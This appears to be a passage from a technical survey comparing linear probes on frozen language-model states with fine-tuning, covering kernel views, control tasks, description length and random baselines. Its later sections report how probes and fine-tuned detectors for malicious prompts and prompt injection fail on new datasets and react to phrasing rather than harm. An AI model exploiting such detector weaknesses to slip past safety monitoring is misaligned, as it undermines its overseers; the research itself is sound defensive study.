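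Fine-tuning could change a feedforward step so that it subtracts $r = \max(0,\ p + s - 1)$ from both entries. Since $r$ is 1 for sarcastic praise and 0 for the other three reviews, only the point for sarcastic praise moves, from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The rule $p + s > 0.5$ then classifies all four reviews correctly.

A small neural network on the frozen states could also solve the problem, as could a linear head at a different layer if the model computes $r$ there. When a linear head fails at one layer, the model may still represent the distinction elsewhere.

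### When fine-tuning is itself a linear model

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, it also amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. Write $f(x; \theta)$ for the score of text $x$ with model weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the weights before fine-tuning. For small changes,

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

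The gradient $\nabla f(x; \theta_0)$ lists how fast the score changes with each weight. It depends only on the text and the original model, so it is a fixed feature vector with one entry per trainable weight. The weight changes $\theta - \theta_0$ multiply these features, just as $w$ multiplies the features in a head.

The hidden state is part of this vector, because the gradient of $w \cdot h$ with respect to $w$ is $h$. The other entries can contain information that a linear head on $h$ can't use. In the sarcasm example, suppose the frozen model already has a unit that computes $r$, but the unit's output weights are zero, so $r$ never reaches the final hidden state. The gradient with respect to those output weights is proportional to $r$ (as long as the head's weights aren't zero). A linear classifier on gradient features can therefore separate the four reviews, which a linear head on $h$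 can't do.

With 125 million weights and a few dozen labels, one might expect severe overfitting. But the fitted classifier depends on the gradients only through comparisons between texts,

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; \theta_0)$$

and it needs just one coefficient per training example. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which theorists first used to study very wide networks with random initial weights.

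In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) examine when fine-tuning behaves like training a linear model on fixed features. A linear approximation of the network must be accurate, and the gradients must stay about the same throughout training. They prove that both conditions hold in very wide models if a prompt turns the task into one that the original model almost solves, because the errors are then small and the weights change little. A new head with random weights breaks this assumption because its first predictions are poor.

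Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a masked language model from 2019, so the numbers are historical. They compared the kernel with prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the model through its label words instead of a new head. On 12 of 14 tasks the kernel did about as well, and eight of those tasks also met both conditions. With 64 labels per class, the accuracies included:

| Task | Kernel | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
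|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie sentiment) | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| AG News (topics) | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| TREC (question types) | 77.8 | 93.2 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 65.5 | 77.3 |

Malladi and colleagues suggest that the failures come from bad prompts, such as the single colon they used for TREC. Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it trailed by only about 3 with one.

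The criteria were lenient, though. The kernel "solved" a task if it reached 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy, and the linear approximation passed if it recovered half of fine-tuning's improvement. A task could therefore pass even if half of that improvement came from changes the linear approximation leaves out.

The kernel also gives one explanation for why LoRA works. At the start of training, one of LoRA's two thin matrices is zero and the other is random, so the gradient for the zero matrix is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. Random projections roughly preserve dot products if the rank is high enough, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This explanation applies only where the kernel describes full fine-tuning.

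A developer can also keep the weights close to their starting values, $\theta_0$. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$ when training RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On SST-2, a fairly strong penalty cut this distance from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. So good solutions exist very close to the original model. The evidence that these solutions are linear is weaker, because milder penalties also shortened the distance but left the model's predictions slightly further from the linear approximation than training without a penalty did.

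Where the kernel view holds, fine-tuning is also a form of feature extraction, since training only reweights quantities that the original model already provides. But those quantities are gradients, which have far more entries than a hidden state. Untrained networks have gradients too, so linear behaviour alone doesn't show that a model has useful features for the task. The kernel's score of 88.3% on SST-2 with 16 labelled examples per class is better evidence, because it is hard to explain unless the original model already had features for sentiment.

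### Recent comparisons on the same labels

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* gives the most detailed recent comparison, although its model, RoBERTa-large, also dates from 2019. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Every method used the same training labels and the same development set of up to 1,024 examples for choosing settings.

| Datasets | Training labels | Linear head | Linear head with a prompt | Combined heads | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
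|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 used in design | 64 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| 11 used in design | 512 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| 11 used in design | 8,192 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| 6 others | 512 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 |
| 6 others | 8,192 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 |

The paper's own method, "combined heads", runs each text through the frozen model 17 times, once unchanged and 16 times inside different prompts, and reads the top 12 layers. It then selects or averages the best of 113 candidate heads, some of them non-linear. The team developed the method on the first 11 datasets and saw their test scores while doing so, so the other six provide a fairer test. Those six are also harder, since most have five or more classes.

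A plain linear head on the last layer scores 6 to 7 points below full fine-tuning with 512 labeled examples and 3 to 5 points below with 8,192. The older GPT-2 results on sentiment and news are similar. Putting the text inside one prompt closes about half of the 512-example gap on the first group and most of it on the second.

A further test in the paper helps show what the extra reading contributes by fitting a single logistic regression, a linear head, to frozen states from all 16 prompts and 12 layers. On the first 11 datasets, this classifier comes within a point of full fine-tuning. On the other six, it is 2.8 points behind with 512 labels and 2.1 behind with 8,192. The strong form of the feature extraction view therefore holds well for easy sentiment and topic tasks and less well for finer distinctions. The combined heads do better, but some of them are non-linear, so they mainly support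 the weak form.

With 64 labels, full fine-tuning and LoRA score about 3 points below the combined heads, and their results vary a lot between runs. Prompt-based fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, although it also changes every weight. It starts from a prompt and label words that already work fairly well, whereas the other two start with a new, randomly initialized head. With 16 labels per class on SST-2, full fine-tuning scores 77.2%, prompt-based fine-tuning 89.9% and the combined heads 92.4%. So the usual advice to freeze the model when labels are scarce may have more to do with the random head than with changing the weights.

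The comparison also depends on the task. On CoLA, the dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, every kind of fine-tuning beats the combined heads once there are 512 labels. The combined heads also need 17 passes per text, and with 8,192 labels they can take up 7.2 gigabytes per task, compared with about 3 megabytes for a LoRA adapter.

### Fine-tuning for better text embeddings

Developers can also fine-tune a model to produce better features in general and then freeze it again. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, did this with two small current models. They had a language model paraphrase Wikipedia sentences, then used LoRA to pull the vectors of each sentence and its paraphrase together and push other pairs apart. Training peaked after roughly 100 steps. They then measured average accuracy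 on the English classification tasks of MTEB, a public benchmark for text embeddings:

| Model and pooling | Frozen | Frozen, with a prompt | With a prompt, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of tokens | 72.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, last token | 68.1 | 70.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, average of tokens | 70.2 | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, last token | 63.0 | 64.1 | 72.5 |

LoRA training raised the score of the last token's state by 7.3 points in Llama and 9.5 in Qwen, compared with the frozen version with no prompt, but that state started well below the average of all tokens. The best result after LoRA was only 2.4 points above the best frozen result for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen. Much of LoRA's effect probably came from gathering information that was already available elsewhere into the last token. The training used no task labels, so LoRA can't have learned the classes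 from them.

On one task, emotion recognition, a classifier on the last-token features of a frozen Llama scored 29.3%. Adding a prompt raised this to 42.8%, general LoRA training to 45.3%, and LoRA training on paraphrases of the task's own sentences to 49.8%. The prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, accounted for two thirds of the total gain.

### How reliable are these comparisons?

Small test sets can make differences between methods look larger than they are. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, used transcripts of people describing a picture to detect signs of dementia. They compared LoRA training on label words with training a three-layer head on the final hidden state. The F1 scores for the impaired group were:

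| Model | Trained on label words | Trained with a head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.06 | 0.82 |

Training on label words did better than training a classification head on four of the five models, but the test set had only 71 people, so a single prediction changes accuracy by 1.4 points. The study also doesn't report whether the model under the head was frozen, so this is weak evidence about fixed features. The clearest result was for MedAlpaca, where training on label words failed almost completely and the head worked well.

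Fine-tuning results also depend on the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of an encoder for detecting unsafe prompts, and the first comparison was inconclusive. After the researchers chose the learning rates on validation data, LoRA gained 1.9 points and the two methods were equivalent, at 84.5% and 84.1%. A classifier on fixed features could easily appear to beat fine-tuning by that much if the fine-tuning were badly set up.

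One unstable dataset can reverse the result of a comparison. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares a method based on optimised questions to a language model with the best of several baselines, including logistic regression on frozen embeddings and full fine-tuning. Over 13 test configurations, the question-based method led by 2.0 points. Without one dataset, on which fine-tuning scored between 23% and 42% depending on the random seed, it trailed by 0.4 points.

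### Why fine-tuning can do worse on new data

Fine-tuning adapts the features to the training texts, which may make them less suitable for other texts. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give the best-known account of this, based on image models, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

In a small numerical example of the mechanism, a model turns an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ into a single feature $B \cdot x$ and multiplies it by a head $v$. The correct output is $20x_1 + 20x_2$. The pretrained feature has $B = (3, 3)$, which is correct except for its scale. All the training inputs have $x_2 = 0$.

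With the features frozen, the head has to satisfy $3v = 20$, so it learns $v = 20/3$. The model is then correct for every input, including those with $x_2 \neq 0$.

Fine-tuning trains $v$ and $B$ together, here starting from $v = 0$. Every training input has $x_2 = 0$, so the second entry of $B$ has zero gradient and never changes. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - B_1^2$ at its starting value of −9 and stops when $vB_1 = 20$, which happens at $v = 4$ and $B = (5, 3)$. The input (1, 0) gets the correct output of $4 \times 5 = 20$, but the unseen input (0, 1) gets $4 \times 3 = 12$ instead of 20, because the head $v$ adjusted to a feature that changed for the training inputs but not for (0, 1).

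Training the head first avoids the problem here, because the model then has no training error when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains and fine-tuning can still improve the fit, but it starts from a sensible head and usually has to change the features much less.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on six image datasets and ten shifted versions of them. In one case they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

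| Method | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen features | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Stopping the fine-tuning early did not remove the gap, even when the stopping point was chosen by its score on the shifted images. Fine-tuning did better than the head on the two datasets whose shifted images closely resembled the originals, as the theory predicts. A direct measurement supports the mechanism only modestly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images almost as much as those of familiar images (0.0167 and 0.0188 on average), whereas in the example above the unseen direction doesn't move at all.

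Recent results on text don't show the same clear advantage for frozen features. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* trained sentiment classifiers on one dataset and tested them on reviews from other sources, using a slightly earlier version of the combined heads. With 512 labels from SST-2, the combined heads scored 91.4% on IMDb and Yelp, against 90.6% for full fine-tuning and 86.8% for prompt-based fine-tuning. With 8,192 labels, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead (93.1% to 92.5%). In a repeat of the 512-label test with six different training sets, full fine-tuning averaged 91.1%, LoRA 91.0% and the combined heads 90.2%.

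How the team chose among frozen heads mattered much more. Heads trained on 8,192 SST-2 labels scored 82.1% on the other reviews when the team chose them using the development set alone, and 92.5% when it also used cross-validation on the training set. The added cross-validation hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test data. Several heads may fit one dataset equally well, and ordinary test scores don't show which of them will work on other data.

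### Leaving out a whole dataset

A stricter test trains a classifier on several datasets for the same task and tests it on one that it has never seen. Researchers repeat this until each dataset has been the unseen one. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for linear heads that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The scores are areas under the ROC curve:

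| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ordinary scores are too high partly because the head can use a prompt's source to predict its label. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source of those prompts determines their label. A linear classifier on the same Llama states identified the source dataset 89% of the time. The safety classifier with 897 parameters discussed earlier had the same flaw. But accuracy also dropped sharply on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that is half malicious.

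Fomin tried removing the directions that identify the source, but results on unseen datasets got 1.75 points worse on average. The directions for source and harm overlap, so removing one damages the other. A two-layer network also did worse than the linear head on Llama, scoring 0.841. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran a similar test on 29 datasets and found that larger heads did better on average, though on one dataset a linear head was the best at detecting attacks and one of the larger heads was the worst. Neither study supports a general rule about which size of head transfers better.

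The same problem occurs with other tasks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained classifiers to judge language learners' proficiency from their writing. Exam questions often differ by level, so a classifier can predict the level from an essay's topic, which fails on a new collection of essays. Coarser classes may transfer better. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), linear classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B rated answers to maths problems. On a different maths dataset, F1 fell to between 10% and 25% for a five-point scale. For a choice between high and low quality, it was between 35% and 62%, which was modest but comparable to the scores on familiar data.

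Fine-tuned models can learn the same shortcuts, and it isn't clear that they avoid them better. Fomin tested two DeBERTa models that other developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. One caught 8% of indirect injections, and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The linear head caught 67% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. But the DeBERTa models were trained on different data from the head, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. A fair test would fine-tune a model again for each left-out dataset, using the same data as the head.

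*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares classifier heads on fixed features with fine-tuned language models on several unseen datasets. The fine-tuned models' results varied a lot with the random seed, and Gemma-3-12B generalised worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because of poor training settings. Training the heads on a few examples from the new data improved them markedly, but the study didn't try this with the fine-tuned models.

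Even a fair comparison on one new dataset might not predict the result on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured the accuracy of OLMo2 and OPT models on several unseen datasets at each stage of fine-tuning. After they accounted for accuracy on familiar data, higher accuracy on one unseen dataset sometimes went with higher accuracy on another and sometimes with lower, depending on the model.

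## How much does the classifier learn from its own labels?

A classifier may learn almost everything from its labels. The word-count classifier on Yelp learned about sentiment entirely from its labels, and a linear classifier on hidden states can learn in much the same way. To find out how much the language model contributed, researchers repeat the experiment with arbitrary labels, fewer labels, an untrained model or the text alone, and see how far the accuracy falls.

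### Cover's counting theorem

A classifier can be perfectly accurate on its own training examples for purely geometric reasons. There are $2^N$ ways to sort $N$ points into two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these that a linear classifier without a constant can reproduce when each point has $d$ features:

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

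The formula requires only that the points be in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $N$ points that some boundary separates. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point in either class, so one labelling becomes two. If not, the labelling can be extended in only one way. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to work with, so the doubling happens for $C(N, d-1)$ labellings, and

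$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

Dividing $C(N, d)$ by $2^N$ gives the share of labellings that a linear classifier can fit. This share equals the probability that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads. With up to $d$ points it is 1, because there are fewer than $d$ tosses. With $2d$ points it is one half. For large $d$, the share falls sharply near $2d$ points. With 4,096 features, as in Llama 2 7B, a linear classifier can fit 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

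With 4,096 features and 1,600 labelled texts, a linear classifier can fit every possible labelling, so perfect training accuracy shows nothing about the language model. The training labels also don't determine the class of a new text. Adding one text makes 1,601 points, still fewer than 4,096, so some boundaries that fit all the training labels put the new text in one class and some put it in the other. Cover shows that, for arbitrary labellings, nearly every new point is ambiguous in this way up to about two examples per feature, and a third are still ambiguous at four examples per feature.

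Using fewer features makes a classifier less able to fit arbitrary labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and hidden states with 2,048 entries, so it kept only the 16 directions in which the states varied most. Almost none of the possible labellings of 784 points are separable with 16 features.

A classifier with good accuracy on held-out texts has done more than memorise its examples. But it may still have learned from its labels which words go with which class, and used the hidden states only as a record of the words.

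### Information and ease of use

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much information the hidden states contain about the label. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label $T$ in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states $R$ are known. By the data processing inequality, $R$ can't contain more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that it doesn't contain less either, as long as different texts always produce different hidden states.

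Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models have this property. They found no two texts with the same states in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states. The earlier example, in which sarcastic and sincere texts shared one hidden state, assumed a perfect predictor. Real models evidently give such texts at least slightly different states. The property holds from random initialisation onwards, so by this measure an untrained model is as informative as a trained one for every task.

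Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing means estimating mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on $I(T; R)$ and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, there is no difference between extracting a property and learning the task. The argument is sound, but it means that mutual information cannot be used to assess the strong form of the feature extraction view, which is about how easily a simple head can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues also call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

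Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of classifiers that someone is able to use. Write $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest average value of $-\log_2 P(\text{correct label})$ that any classifier in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it reads $X$, and $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the lowest value without reading anything. The usable information is

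$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, computation can increase it. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader can use that information only after decrypting the message.

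The earlier sarcasm example, in which a review is positive when exactly one of $p$ and $s$ equals 1, shows the same effect with a linear classifier. If all four combinations are equally common, $p$ and $s$ together contain 1 bit about the class. But the best linear classifier gives each class a probability of one half for every review, so the usable information is zero. If a feedforward step adds an entry $r$ that is 1 only when $p$ and $s$ are both 1, then $p + s - 2r$ is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

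This definition still refers to the best classifier in $\mathcal{V}$, regardless of how many labeled examples it takes to find it. The word counts on Yelp would therefore score highly.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. No language model can have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

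They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, the two-layer language model of 2018. The figures are percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
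| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the network with 1,000 units are almost equally accurate on the real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but the network also learned most of the arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. A probe can combine what it has memorised with what the model has computed, so the linear probe's 26 points of selectivity don't measure how much of its accuracy comes from ELMo.

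Control tasks are harder to design for whole texts, because a word recurs in the test set with the same arbitrary tag but a whole review normally doesn't recur. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Many studies instead shuffle the labels among the training texts. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-class task on 13 models, and accuracy fell from between 69% and 91% with the real labels to about 33%, which is chance. Even the most powerful probe would score at chance, because shuffled training labels contain nothing that could help predict new ones, yet the study takes the drop as evidence that its probes depend on meaningful labels. Shuffling is a useful check for errors, since a higher score would reveal a leak between training and test data, but it can't measure how much a probe learns by itself.

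A better control assigns arbitrary labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model would succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The study therefore gave all states at the same position one random label. In a second control, it shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) similarly extends control tasks to numerical targets by giving each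 word sequence an arbitrary value.

### Does control accuracy depend only on the probe?

Selectivity is easiest to interpret if control accuracy depends only on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested whether it does by running a part-of-speech task and its control on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. It compared two ordinary probes with a trained prefix, which is related to the soft prompt and steers the frozen model towards a token for the right class.

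| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, control tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Every probe has much lower control accuracy on the random model than on the trained one, even though the control tags are equally arbitrary for both. Trained hidden states make it easier to recognise which word is present, and recognising the word is half of the control task.

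The two ways of judging a probe can also give opposite results. The prefix has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but on the random model it barely beats always giving the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least.

Because of this objection, selectivity has a narrower use. It can still show that one probe memorises arbitrary labels more readily than another with similar accuracy on the same hidden states. Across layers or models, a difference in selectivity may only reflect how easily a probe can identify words. In ELMo, for example, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% to 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). They suggested that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more. So the layer with the higher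 accuracy doesn't necessarily represent parts of speech better.

### Description length

The number of labels a probe needs is closer to what the strong form of the view is about. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn it into a single number. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first batch without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both people then train the same probe on that batch. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so a good probe makes the second batch cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With batches ending at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

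$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 P_i\left(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels gives to the next batch.

Suppose there are 1,600 reviews in two classes. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then takes 0.5 bits per label for the next 300 and 0.3 for the last 1,200, the total is 610 bits. A second probe that takes 0.9 and then 0.5 bits per label has a total of 970 bits. Both might be equally accurate after training on all 1,600 reviews, but the second had to learn more from its labels.

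Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for the real tags first and for the control tags second:

| Hidden states | Accuracy (%) | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors below ELMo's first layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

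Sending the tags without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones. This can happen because an arbitrary tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the words around it ("love" can be a noun or a verb). But encoding the arbitrary tags took 75% more bits than encoding the real ones, since the probe had to learn each word's tag separately. Which tags had the higher accuracy also depended on the probe's settings, with the arbitrary tags ahead in eight of ten, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

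A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave code lengths similar to the first version's. On ELMo's first layer, the trained probe kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones. The arbitrary tags thus required a larger probe as well as more labels.

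A short code doesn't prove that the hidden states are special, because a probe on plain word counts will also have a short code if one word identifies the class. Code length therefore needs a baseline as much as accuracy does.

### Randomly initialised models

Random weights can't contain anything learned from text, but classifiers on randomly initialised models often do well. The reason is clearest for an average of word vectors. If word $v$ has the random vector $e_v$ and makes up a share $n_v$ of the text, a linear classifier on the average computes

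$$w \cdot \sum_v n_v e_v = \sum_v n_v\, (w \cdot e_v)$$

This is a word-count classifier in which word $v$ has the weight $w \cdot e_v$. There are usually more words than dimensions, so the weights can't all be set independently, but the classifier can still learn which words matter by fitting $w$.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one. The code lengths differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits. With the word vectors alone, the code length was 462 kilobits, so even random mixing of neighbouring words helped. Random mixing helped little for labelling phrases, where the code length was 570 kilobits with the trained model, 1,081 with the random one and 1,149 with the word vectors alone.

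A probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends heavily on which weights are random. In Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors, a linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly. When Li and colleagues randomized all the weights in a copy of GPT-2, a linear probe tagged only 38.8% correctly. The datasets and architectures also differed, so the word vectors may not explain the whole gap. Still, a fully random model is an easy baseline to beat, and beating it doesn't show that the layers above the word vectors learned anything.

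*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about classes of animals, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The areas under the ROC curve were between 0.50 and 0.58 when the language model had random weights, and 1.0 for all four probes when it had its trained weights. Training the model clearly made the difference, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the word vectors.

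*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from IMDb reviews, predicted sentiment better than chance. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends comparing a trained model with randomised copies of itself rather than with chance. In its tests on probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also suggests resetting only some blocks of the network, or using partly trained checkpoints, to help locate where training made the difference.

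### Classifiers that read only the text

A baseline without a language model takes even less compute. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, followed by a linear classifier trained on the same labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always predicting the most common class and the best classifier that uses only the text.

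In several recent studies the probe's advantage survives:

- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for sentiment with hidden states and 0.83 with TF-IDF. It attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning a count of separate words misses.
- *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a query requires, and included 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. On these, the probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on which aspect of the capability they predicted.
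- *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained its classifiers on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets. TF-IDF did significantly worse there than a probe with attention over the tokens.

Tests that use misleading wording or new datasets are more informative, because word statistics learned from the training texts are less likely to help the classifier.

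The advantage of hidden states nearly vanishes in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and their accuracy exceeded 98% on data similar to the training data. But naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, using only counts of words and short word sequences. Because this simple classifier was already so accurate, the dataset could hardly have shown any benefit from hidden states.

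Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 21% of the cleaned HarmBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the figure rose to 98%, so the probe had been reacting to the phrasing. The probes mostly failed on other datasets of malicious prompts. A probe on Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4% accuracy on familiar data to 0% on HarmBench, classifying every malicious prompt as harmless.

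Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their conclusion is convincing for these probes, but it isn't evidence that the hidden states lack a usable distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The malicious and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, so the probes could fit the labels equally well by phrasing or by harm. Fomin's heads, trained on 17 datasets at a time, generalized much better to the one left out. They probably learned a better distinction from the more varied labels, though the two studies use different measures.

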